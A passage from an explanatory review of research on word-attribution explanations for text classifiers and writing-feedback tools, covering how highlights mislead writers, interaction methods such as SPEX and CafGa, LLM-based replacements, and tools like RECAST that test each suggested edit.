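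Training a model on the results of real edits worked better. Two Qwen models that Karvonen and colleagues trained this way became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, roughly matching Opus 4.8. A model trained on another model's results predicted that model as well as it could predict itself. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, often with specific predictions that were wrong.

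#### Why the predictor may ignore the explanation

A language model can do well in a simulation test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four models with at most 15 billion parameters to predict the labels that classifiers had given to texts. Half the texts were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the predictors scored over 70% with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They were apparently classifying the texts themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

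Adding LIME attributions or other explanations changed few of the predictors' answers. The gains were small for three of the four models, and the pattern reversed for Llama-3.1-8B. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the predictors may have ignored them because the task was easy enough without them.

Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. If the classes are called "Class 1" and "Class 2", an explanation can score well by revealing which is which. When Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only named the class, it scored higher than all the real ones it was compared with. Larger models might use explanations better, but a high score on such a test still wouldn't mean that the explanation had taught anyone how the classifier works.

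### How often does a recommended change backfire?

None of these studies reports how often changing a red word lowers the score, which a writer would want to know.

Arora and colleagues probably came closest to having the data to measure how often editing a highlighted word moves the score the wrong way. Their participants made about 7.5 edits per review, or roughly 3,750 edits on training reviews in each group of 25, and the website updated the score after each edit. But the paper reports the total contribution of edits to highlighted words, which can show a large reduction even when many edits failed. If ten edits each lower the classifier's confidence by 3 points and five others each raise it by 2, the total is a reduction of 20 points, even though a third of the edits raised the confidence. The share of switched labels has the same problem, because a review counts as a success no matter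 how many edits moved the score the wrong way before one switched the label.

The other numbers measure something else. Mayne and colleagues found that 6% to 15% of explanations were misleading, but these were written explanations of classifications, and models rather than people made the predictions. Lukassen and colleagues changed three inputs at once, and a wrong prediction could have come from the SHAP values or from the model reading them. In the tests with new questions or new texts, nobody changed a recommended word.

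Some tools now warn users about the gap. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector that lets people select features of a text and see an adjusted probability that a machine wrote it. The software subtracts the selected features' attributions from the original log odds and converts the result back into a probability. A note beside the result explains that the detector wasn't run again. The warning is sensible, but users can't learn from it how close the adjusted probability usually is to the one a rerun would give.

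Researchers could measure the failure rate without much difficulty. They could have writers replace only one highlighted word, then score both versions of the text, several times each if the model's scores vary. They could count how often the score moved against the advice and compare this with replacements of words that were not highlighted. With 400 independent edits, they could estimate a failure rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points.

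Further experiments would also need to use the kind of score that writers now receive. Participants in these experiments predicted the outputs of BERT, RoBERTa and other small classifiers, edited text to change those outputs, or predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. None of them tried to improve a draft that a current language model would score. The failure rate could be lower for such a model if it responds more consistently to meaning, or higher if it takes more of the context into account.

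## Is the fault in the explanation or in how people read it?

A writer who follows a highlight and loses points can't easily tell what went wrong. The explanation may have been wrong about the model. This could happen with Wang and colleagues' tool, because shifting the attributions could turn a helpful word like "daily" red.

An explanation can also be right but look absurd, so the writer ignores it or guesses at a reason. For example, one classifier of car-product reviews treats the word "fit" as a sign of a bad review, which isn't a bug even though it sounds like one.

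A reader may also misunderstand a correct explanation, as P13 did when she took a projection for "desirable" as a guide to "desired".

Whether an explanation is wrong depends on how the tool defines its numbers. In the "daily walk" example, the Shapley value of +3 for "every day" was a correct average, although deleting the phrase raised the score by 4 points. A writer who expected to lose 3 points by deleting it would have misread the value. If the tool had labelled the +3 "points you would lose by deleting this", the explanation itself would have been wrong.

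### Why "problems" predicts a good review

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked at highlights that are right but seem absurd. They trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each of five kinds of Amazon product, each on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. These classifiers give each word a fixed weight regardless of the words around it.

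Some weights were surprising, with "problems" counting towards a positive review and "fit" towards a negative one. But the classifiers also did well on new reviews, and leaving out any of the words used in the main experiment made them significantly less accurate, so these weights were not accidents of the training data.

These word scores come from how people write reviews. Happy customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The classifier can't combine "no" with "problems", and "no" may not have been in its input at all, since Qu and colleagues removed very common words before training. It therefore assigns the whole phrase's positive score to "problems". "Fit" is negative because buyers expect a car part to fit and mostly mention it when it doesn't. "Minutes" is positive for car products because people install them in minutes, but negative for pet products because they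 break within minutes.

Fake hotel reviews pose a similar puzzle. Qu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the word "Chicago" strongly suggests that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan note that fake reviews tend to be less specific about the layout of a place and use less concrete language. This is a plausible reason for the finding, since someone who has never seen the room can still name the city.

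Suppose someone writes "These mats fit perfectly" and the tool colours "fit" red. The highlight is correct, and deleting the word would raise the score, but it would also remove the most useful information in the sentence. A writer who knows why "fit" is red can see that the reason doesn't apply here and keep the word. If only the score matters, the writer can delete it anyway.

### Do reasons help?

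Qu and colleagues then showed 300 people four puzzling words each. For each word, people judged whether it suggested a positive or negative review, described how reviewers might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, but participants didn't know that. People who had no help answered the first question correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered both the first and last questions correctly 25% of the time.

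The other groups got material from which they could work out the reason:

- a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive and how many negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems", sorted by sentiment
- the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

The pie chart improved people's answers, which is unsurprising because it more or less showed them the correct ones. But people who saw only the chart did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no help did, and they were not significantly better at describing how reviewers use the word. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's reasoning without understanding it.

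Reading whole reviews took longer and did not significantly improve judgements of direction. The phrases improved both those judgements and the descriptions. People given the phrases and the chart did better than the group with no help on every main measure except confidence, which none of the material raised. One participant worked out that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

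A tool wouldn't need to explain every highlight this way. Qu and colleagues used BART, a fairly small language model, to label the sentiment that each of 600 words suggested, and its labels correlated at 0.91 with people's. A tool could use a model like this to find the highlights that will puzzle readers and add phrases only to those.

It is less clear how to do this for a large language model that scores text by following instructions. The pie chart and the phrases came from labelled training reviews, which such a model may not have. Its response to the word "problems" may also depend on the rest of the sentence, so a list of typical phrases might not explain why the word is highlighted in a particular draft.

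### Long words look more important

People can misread even a highlight that looks sensible. To study this, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of 150 short review sentences at random in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They presented the colours to 50 people on Mechanical Turk as an explanation of an AI system that classifies sentiment. People rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were the only information about the model, so if anything else affected the ratings, people were misreading the display.

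Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words also got higher ratings in shorter sentences, later in the session, and when they expressed strong feelings.

Word length had a small effect on the ratings. In Schuff and colleagues' statistical model, which uses a continuous scale where one rating point spans about 2 units, length changes the rating by at most about 1 unit (half a point). Going from the palest colour to the strongest changes it by more than 10 units (at least five points). So length is unlikely to make a pale word look like the worst one in a message, but it could affect which of two similarly coloured words a writer changes first.

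Schuff and colleagues found the effect of length again with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and with 60 people who saw real attributions from integrated gradients.

The study with 60 people also tested two corrections. One was a bar chart, separate from the text, with a bar for each word. The other used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and adjusted the colours accordingly. For example, it made the colour of a short word stronger if people were likely to underrate it.

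Bars removed the effect of word length almost completely, which supports Schuff and colleagues' suggestion that long words look important because they have a larger coloured area. The adjusted colours removed the drift in ratings over the session, but they replaced the original length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. People still judged words partly by their rank within the sentence, although the bars' fixed top and bottom should have made this unnecessary.

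### Does a word's neighbour matter?

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used the same kind of rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. In the first experiment, 64 people saw random colours, and in the second, 36 people saw SHAP values for a real model. The study distinguished neighbouring words on the left from those on the right, and neighbours in the same phrase, such as "ice" and "hockey", from unrelated ones.

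When the colours were assigned at random, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was strongly coloured and the two formed a phrase. Strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase made the word seem less important, apparently by contrast.

These results are less secure than those for word length, which had a clear effect in both experiments. Three of the four kinds of neighbour had a significant effect in the first experiment, but two of the p-values were .038 and .049. The fourth kind, a neighbour on the right in the same phrase, had no significant effect in the first experiment (p = .58) but was the only kind that did in the second (p = .01). The study suggests that the results of the two experiments differed because SHAP values within a sentence depend on one another, whereas random colours don't. It may also be that the second experiment was too small,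 or that some of the effects were chance. The study reports the effects as curves and significance tests, not rating points, so it's hard to say how much they would matter to a writer. It did not test a correction, but it questions whether tools should go on presenting explanations word by word.

None of these participants edited anything. The ratings show that people can misjudge a word's importance, but not how often this leads to worse edits.

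### Readers supply their own reasons

Some participants in Schuff and colleagues' study confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One saw that the full stop in "Room was amazing." was red but rated it only 3, because a full stop didn't seem important. The higher ratings for emotional words suggest the same confusion.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (2022), argue that language makes this habit especially tempting. Fluent readers understand text without conscious effort, so they have an intuition about nearly every word. A highlight says that a word matters but not why, and readers fill the gap from their own knowledge of the language. They may then accept or reject the explanation for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. A simplified version of their argument has four outcomes:

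| | Looks sensible to the reader | Looks absurd to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the model | Reader believes it, correctly | Reader learns something new, dismisses it or invents a reason |
| Wrong about the model | Reader believes it, incorrectly | Reader doubts it, correctly, but still doesn't know how the model works |

This is a thought experiment, not a measurement. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also assume that language models learn the form of language but not its meaning, which is contentious, especially for current models. But their argument doesn't really depend on this, because a reader can invent a wrong reason for a highlight however well the model understands the text.

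The reason a writer invents for a highlight determines the edit. If "just" is red in "Just walk daily", a writer who thinks it is padding will delete it and gain points, while one who thinks it is too casual will change it to "simply" and lose points. Both reasons are sensible, and the highlight is not evidence for one over the other.

Some evidence suggests that people judge explanations this way. Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite experiments by Lai and Tan in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations that showed which features mattered did not improve people's decisions and led them to rely too much on incorrect predictions. Explanations that showed similar examples reduced this overreliance.

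But a plausible explanation doesn't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. People tended towards their own intuitive choices, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. Perhaps an explanation gives people something specific to disagree with. Neither this distrust nor the trust that random heatmaps produced came from knowledge of the model.

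### What better presentation can fix

Changing how an explanation is presented can fix some misreadings. Showing word scores as bars stops long words from looking too important, and showing typical phrases helps people understand a highlight that is strange but correct. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest occasionally asking users questions to check their understanding, which could catch reasons they have invented before those reasons lead to bad edits.

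A tool can also include a note that each number applies to one deletion at a time, which would stop a writer from adding up the gains for "every day" and "daily". *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one counters what people might wrongly infer from the other. For a red word, a tool could show one replacement that raises the score next to a similar one that lowers it. P13 might then have been less surprised by "desired", but she still wouldn't have known its score before she tried it.

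Clearer presentation cannot correct a wrong prediction. The prediction may be wrong because the attribution misdescribes the model, or because the tool predicts the effect of an edit that the attribution doesn't cover. Lukassen and colleagues point out that many users lack the statistical knowledge needed to understand attributions, which is a good reason to put them into plain words. But in their tests, as in Hong and Roth's, fluent prose added little to the attributions' predictive value.

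Clearer presentation can make a wrong prediction more harmful. When the shifted attributions turned "daily" red, someone who read the display correctly would have deleted the word and lost points, while someone who misread it might have left the word alone.

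## Do explanations of phrases, word combinations or realistic replacements give better advice?

Some remedies change what an explanation's numbers measure, not just how they are labelled or charted. The numbers may measure the effect of a phrase, several words together, a realistic replacement or a named quality such as cohesion. Explanations that include combinations of words predict the effect of removing words much better than ordinary attributions do. But the studies in this section did not have people edit a text to raise its score, so they don't show whether any of these remedies gives writers better advice.

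### Cutting a text into phrases

Chen and colleagues, whose method picked out "waste of good", explain a score by repeatedly cutting the text into smaller pieces. The software considers every place where it could cut the text in two. For each possible cut, it estimates how strongly the two pieces interact, and it cuts where the interaction is weakest. It then repeats this with the pieces until only single words are left. Words that the model treats as a unit should stay together longest.

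The software also runs the model on each piece alone:

score of a piece = probability of the predicted label − highest probability of any other label

If there are two labels and the model gives a phrase a 90% probability of being negative, the phrase gets a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 towards "negative".

BERT labelled one favourable film review correctly, and the method showed that it had treated "not a bad" as a unit. An older kind of network missed the connection and mislabelled the review because of "bad". A word-level display with "bad" in red might tempt a writer to change it to "good", which would produce "not a good".

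The method is therefore more useful for interactions between neighbouring words than for those between words further apart. In "Go for a daily walk every day", the smallest piece that contains both "daily" and "every day" also includes "walk". A piece's score also describes what the model does with that piece alone, which may differ from the effect of changing it in the full text.

Chen and colleagues tested the method by deleting the 20% of words it ranked highest. On short reviews, BERT's probability for its original label fell by an average of 48 percentage points, compared with 46 when they chose the words with the plain deletion test. On longer reviews, the figures were 41 and 34. But the plain deletion test sometimes did better when they deleted fewer words, and someone revising a short message usually changes only a few.

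They also showed nine people the top word or phrase from 100 reviews and asked them to guess the older network's label. People were right 89% of the time with this method and 82% with the deletion test. With BERT, the more accurate classifier, they guessed right only 75% of the time.

### Searching for combinations

Interaction methods can also link words that are not next to each other. The invented "daily walk" scores show what such an explanation could look like. Let a be 1 if the message contains "every day" and b be 1 if it contains "daily", and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

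score = 50 + 10a + 8b − 14ab

This gives all four scores exactly. The best additive formula is 53.5 + 3a + b, which gives its highest prediction, 57.5, for the message with both additions. That message actually scores 54, lower than the message with either addition alone. The additive formula has an R² of only 0.17, where 1 would mean perfect predictions.

Kang and colleagues give a real example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Word-level methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive attributions, which might suggest that "fails" is a good word for a favourable review. Their method, SPEX, identified the pair "never fails" instead.

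A 100-word text has about 79 million combinations of up to five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter much. It hides words in patterns based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each important combination produces a recognisable pattern of changes in the score, which SPEX uses to identify the words in that combination.

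ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, reaches the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. It does this by relying on a further assumption that when a combination of several words matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. The software hides random sets of words and records the scores. It then trains a series of small decision trees to predict those scores, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and extracts the important combinations from the trees.

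The table shows how well SPEX and two word-level methods predicted the output of DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, when Kang and colleagues hid random sets of words in film reviews. The last three columns give R².

| Words in review | Model runs per review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | about 22,000 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
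| 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The improvement over LIME is large at the length of a typical exercise message, but a tool may not need SPEX at that length. A formula with a term for every pair of words reached 0.93 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, and adding a term for every group of three raised this to 0.98. For reviews of up to 14 words, scoring every possible combination of hidden words would have taken fewer runs than SPEX used.

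Results were weaker when a generative model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered questions about short passages. SPEX's R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 depending on the length of the passage, compared with 0.29 to 0.46 for LIME. A large language model that marks essays may also be harder to predict than a small sentiment classifier.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs for a text with n words or other units, which is about 5,000 to 20,000 runs for a 300-word review. The same rule would give roughly 300 to 1,200 runs for a 30-word message, although they did not test texts that short. That many runs may be practical with a small network, but it is a lot for live feedback from a large language model.

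Both methods address the failure in which one edit changes the effect of another. Like ordinary attributions, though, they don't cover replacements.

The explanations are also hard to read. ProxySPEX kept about 200 terms for a film review, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than single-word attributions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 work on highlight explanations, describes displays that link pairs of phrases from different parts of a text and calls these pairs more natural than pairs of single tokens. Most writers would probably understand a line between "daily" and "every day".

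Software could also use the terms without showing them to the writer. Butler and colleagues had software search the fitted formula for the set of words whose removal would change the model's output most. Removing those words changed the output over 20% more than removing words chosen with an additive formula. A writing tool could search for helpful deletions in the same way, then run the model once to check the best one.

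Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini was still wrong 92.1% of the time on a true-or-false question about pulling the lever. According to SHAP, the two uses of "trolley" did the most harm. SPEX found that both uses were harmful in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. Someone rewording the prompt might therefore try changing any of those words, not just "trolley".

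Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's combinations with human annotations and found that the two matched well. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations listed items without recording how they combined. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

### Letting users group the words

A person can often see which words belong together without thousands of model runs. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words before it calculates Shapley values. Users start with single words, sentences or paragraphs and then select phrases to separate out. The tool removes random selections of groups, runs the model ten times on each version, and counts the answers that meet a condition, such as containing "no".

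In one example, GPT-4o mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Attributions for whole sentences showed that the model had used the right two sentences, but not which facts in them. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This score measures how quickly the model's output changes as the tool removes groups of words, starting with the most important, and how quickly it recovers as the tool puts them back in the same order.

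Grouping words avoids splitting a phrase that the model treats as a unit. It also reduces the computation needed, since eight groups have only 256 possible combinations. But it can hide interactions within a group. Suppose a tool treats "daily" and "every day" as one group. Removing the group lowers the score from 54 to 50, so its deletion-test result is +4. That result is correct, but it would encourage the writer to keep both, even though deleting either one alone would raise the score.

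Ten people used CafGa to create explanations by grouping words by hand. Four machine-learning specialists then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and chose the most helpful of each set of three. On average, they chose the hand-grouped explanation 64% of the time, and the automatic ones 28% and 8% of the time. This is encouraging, but the study was small and measured preferences, and the students in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment rated LIME highly even though it made their predictions worse.

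People without machine learning experience gave CafGa 6.3 out of 7 for helping them understand the model but only 3.0 for ease of use. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the fidelity score is somewhat circular, because both the explanation and the test depend on removing text. Users might also keep regrouping the words until the explanation matches what they already believe. The fidelity score gives some protection against this, since a grouping that looks sensible can still score low.

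### Filling the gaps with real words

Deleting words often produces text that nobody would write, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". A model trained on ordinary sentences may respond to such fragments unpredictably, and the attributions then partly reflect those responses. LIME is especially prone to this because it deletes, on average, half of the words from each copy of the text.

One remedy is to have a language model fill the gap. Input marginalisation, a method from 2020, compares the original word with a weighted average over possible replacements:

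a_i = f(x) − Σ over words w of p(w) × f(x with w in place of word i)

Here p(w) is the language model's probability for w in that position. The original method applies this to log odds, but the idea is the same. The attribution now compares the word with the words that would normally appear there, instead of with nothing. This is closer to what a writer does when replacing a word.

However, in *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that replacing a word with a realistic alternative was better than deleting it. They tested this on BERT classifiers and also used BERT to choose the replacements.

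A major problem is that the original word is often the likeliest one to fill its own gap. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose the text scores 60 with "hot" and would score 20 with any other word. The attribution is then

60 − (0.9997 × 60 + 0.0003 × 20) = 0.012

A writer would see almost no colour on a word even if replacing it would lower the score by 40 points. Pham and colleagues found that the attributions of such words stayed close to zero even after they randomised part of the classifier. The attributions mainly reflected how predictable the words were.

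Single-word tests also have little need to fill the gap, because deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The copies that LIME uses, with many words missing, lowered it by 16 to 26 points, which probably explains why filling the gaps helped LIME a little. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill all the gaps in LIME's copies, then removed the words with the highest attributions from a set of reviews and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell slightly further than with ordinary LIME, which suggests that the removed words were more informative. The new attributions did not match the words people had marked as important any better than ordinary LIME's did.

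Pham and colleagues also found that the best attribution method depended on how they tested it. Attributions calculated by deleting words did best when the test deleted the top-ranked words, while input marginalisation did best when BERT replaced them. They regard this as a bias in the tests, which is fair if the aim is to find the better method overall. But it also suggests that an attribution works best for the kind of edit used to calculate it, so a tool that expects writers to replace words should measure replacements.

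*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution based on masked text is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. A company that trains its own scoring model could include masked text in the training data, which would make deletion results more reliable.

#### LIME with a large language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write replacement words. For each copy of the text, the software chooses which words to replace, and Claude must leave the rest unchanged. An earlier method let the language model paraphrase freely, which changed several things at once and made it hard to tell which change had moved the score.

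Claude writes 20 versions of each text in response to one prompt, trying to preserve the classifier's label in half of them and change it in the other half. The software scores all 20 and fits a linear model, as LIME does.

Mihaila and colleagues compared the attributions with words that people marked as important in 150 short texts. The table shows how often a marked word got a higher attribution than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

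| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to the broken text it creates by removing words. This can't be the whole reason, because SHAP also removed words and did much better on toxicity and grammar.

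The larger problem is that agreement with people doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A classifier may rely on words that look irrelevant, as Qu and colleagues found with "problems", and an explanation that correctly highlighted them would score lower on this test. LIME-LLM may have an advantage here, because the versions Claude writes depend on which words it treats as carrying the meaning. When GPT-4.1 filled the gaps instead, the sentiment result fell from 0.68 to 0.58 with the same classifier.

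LIME-LLM addresses broken text and includes real replacements, but its linear model reduces their effects to one number per word. If "wanted" gets a low number, the writer still can't tell whether "desirable" and "desired" would affect the score differently. The 20 versions themselves might be more useful, since each is a fluent text with a known score.

### Feedback on named qualities

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations of fake reviews, and the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

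Feedback on named qualities gives writers this kind of reason. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) divided two broad traits of school writing into four subtraits each. The trait "purpose and organisation", for example, covers the introduction, paragraph organisation, transitions and conclusion. Four human markers scored 225 pieces of writing by middle school students, with two readings of each piece. GPT-4o mini then scored the subtraits from 0 to 3, with a separate prompt for each.

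Human scores for the two traits correlated at 0.72 and 0.77 with the average human scores for their subtraits, so the subtraits account for a little over half of the variation in the trait scores. This shows that the subtraits are a reasonable breakdown of what people mark, but both correlations use only human scores, so they don't measure how well the language model marks the subtraits.

Andrade-Lotero and colleagues measured agreement between markers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, penalising large differences more than small ones. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human markers ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 across the subtraits, compared with 0.38 to 0.68 among the human markers. High-stakes tests typically require 0.70.

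The model's scores were fairly consistent, with an average difference of less than 0.3 points between runs, but the model rarely used the ends of the scale. It almost never gave the top score for transitions, so a student who improved from a 2 to a 3 would probably see no change in score. When human markers gave a conclusion a 0, the model also gave it a 0 only 14% of the time.

The model also quoted passages as evidence for its scores, but it often selected too much text. For transitions, a human marker highlighted individual linking words, while the model selected whole sentences containing them. When an essay had no conclusion, the human marker highlighted nothing and the model selected the entire text.

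Subtrait feedback addresses the mismatch between explanations of single words and a score that depends on the whole text. Wang and colleagues also hoped to reduce this mismatch, by naming missing concepts. But subtrait feedback doesn't necessarily describe what a scoring model used. If one prompt produces an essay's overall score and another produces its score for the conclusion, a low score for the conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion lowered the overall score, because the low score may reflect a weakness that had no effect on the overall score. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues hope to use subtrait scores to train a model that explains trait scores, but they did not do this in their pilot or ask students to revise.

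A tool can avoid this problem by calculating the overall score from the scores for each quality, as *iRULER* does with its weighted sum. A low creativity score then lowers the overall score by an amount the writer can work out. But the writer still has to guess how an edit will change the individual scores, and one edit can change several. Adding a quotation might raise the evidence score by one point but lower the transitions score by two, which would reduce the overall score if the two have equal weight.

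## Does testing each edit before suggesting it solve the problem?

Testing an edit prevents the most direct failure, in which a writer makes the recommended change and the score moves the wrong way. The projected score is correct if the software has already scored the writer's exact final text and the model always gives the same text the same score. But when writers combine suggestions or use their own words, they produce a text that the software hasn't scored. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better text. In one large test, people who edited toxic comments with such a tool got a passing score from the model more often than people who edited without it, but human readers found their versions more toxic.

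### Highlighting only words with a better alternative

*RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for people whose comments a filter has flagged as toxic. The score is the probability, as a percentage, that a comment is toxic, so here a lower score is better. It comes from a version of BERT trained on 312,735 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

For a given word, the software collects up to 30 possible replacements. Ten are the words with the most similar embeddings, and 20 are the words that BERT rates likeliest in that position. The word gets a yellow highlight only if it meets three conditions:

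- the model's attention weight on the word is above 0.2
- at least one replacement has a toxicity score below 40% on its own
- putting that replacement into the comment lowers the score of the whole comment.

Because of the last condition, a yellow word in RECAST always comes with a tested improvement. Wang and colleagues also filtered their suggestions by projected score, but their tool coloured three words red even when it had no improvement to suggest.

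Wright and colleagues used attention because it took 99 milliseconds to calculate, compared with 1,880 for integrated gradients. The two methods matched the words that the researchers had marked as toxic about equally well. They acknowledge that attention is only a "rough and weak proxy" for an explanation, but they use it only to choose which words to test. When it is wrong, the writer misses a suggestion but doesn't get a false one.

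The score at the top of the screen updates as the writer types. With this feature, P13 could have seen the effect of "desired" before submitting it. Writers can also select a phrase and get replacements for several words at once. BERT fills all the gaps jointly so that the new words fit together, and the software ranks the results by toxicity.

### Two good suggestions can make a bad pair

Wright and colleagues write that their controls "ensure that no replacement makes the result worse". This is true of one replacement at a time. Suppose a tool that scores exercise messages suggests "great" for two different words, with these invented scores:

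| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| A nice walk is good for you | 50 |
| A great walk is good for you | 54 |
| A nice walk is great for you | 55 |
| A great walk is great for you | 48 |

Both suggestions pass the test because each raises the score on its own, one from 50 to 54 and the other from 50 to 55. But a writer who accepts both ends up with 48, a loss of 2 points, because the interaction between the edits (48 − 54 − 55 + 50 = −11) outweighs the separate gains of 4 and 5.

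Coscia, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe a similar scenario involving *iScore*, a tool that shows how language models score summaries of textbook passages. The models give one score for content and another for wording. An engineer revises two plagiarised summaries. Reordering the sentences raises both scores slightly, and paraphrasing them also raises both. Doing both raises the content score further but lowers the wording score.

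A tool can avoid bad pairs by testing its suggestions again after every edit. Once the writer has accepted one "great", the other no longer passes, because it would take the score from 54 to 48. If the writer makes one tested change at a time, the score never falls. But this method can stop too early, because it never suggests two changes that help only in combination.

Finding those pairs means testing them, and the number of tests grows quickly. A 30-word message with 30 alternatives for each word has 30 × 30 = 900 single replacements. There are 435 ways to choose two of the words and 900 ways to replace each pair, which makes 391,500 double replacements. At 100 scores per second, testing the single replacements would take 9 seconds, the double replacements about 65 minutes, and the triple replacements almost 13 days.

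Testing fewer words helps a lot. If only three words get enough attention to qualify, there are 90 single replacements and 29,790 combinations of any size, which the same computer could score in about five minutes. But the best edit may involve a word that didn't qualify.

If a large language model does the scoring, a long search can also select an edit whose score is high only by chance. Suppose that none of the 900 single replacements makes a real difference, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the physics essays that Yeadon and colleagues had marked. The highest of the 900 scores will be nearly 10 points too high on average, and the tool will present that edit as a large improvement. A simple remedy is to score the winning edit again and show the writer only the new score.

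### Searching the model for combinations

Nilforoshan and Wu found a much faster way to look for combinations, but it works only for certain models. They use random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on whether a text is high or low quality. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, such as a length of at most 20 and an emotion level of at most 10, that ends in a vote.

Their method, perturbation analysis, takes each path that ends in a vote for high quality and finds the smallest change that would make the text meet all of the path's conditions. If that means changing two features, the software evaluates both changes together. About 40 features give around a trillion possible sets of features to change, but the software only has to check the paths in the trees. It produces feedback in about a tenth of a second.

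The software then gives each change an impact:

impact = (rise in predicted quality ÷ number of features changed) × confidence

In the earlier example, lowering emotion alone had 95% confidence, and lowering it less while adding length had 75%. If moving from low to high quality counts as a rise of 1, the first change has an impact of 0.95 and the second 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Each feature's total is the sum of the impacts of all the changes that involve it, so emotion gets 1.325 and length gets 0.375. The full method also corrects for features that appear often because they are near the top of the trees.

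The software examines one tree at a time, so it doesn't confirm that an edit would change the whole forest's vote. It then averages the features in broad groups, such as readability, and shows prewritten advice for the group with the highest impact. A writer might therefore learn that the review needs more detail, but not how much more.

The advice still worked fairly well. Nilforoshan and Wu had 81 people write a review of their laptop and 91 write a profile as an Airbnb host. Everyone got feedback and could revise. Experts rated the texts from before and after the feedback from 1 to 7. The table shows the average gain for three of the four kinds of feedback, including the older method of advising writers to make unusual features more typical.

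| Feedback | Laptop reviews | Host profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, on the whole text | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation analysis, on the whole text | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Perturbation analysis, on the whole text and its parts | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Perturbation analysis did significantly better than the older method on both tasks. Adding advice on separate parts of the text helped significantly only for the reviews, which had more parts. The groups were small, with 21 to 26 people each, and no control group revised without feedback. Six people complained that some or all of the advice stayed the same after they edited their text.

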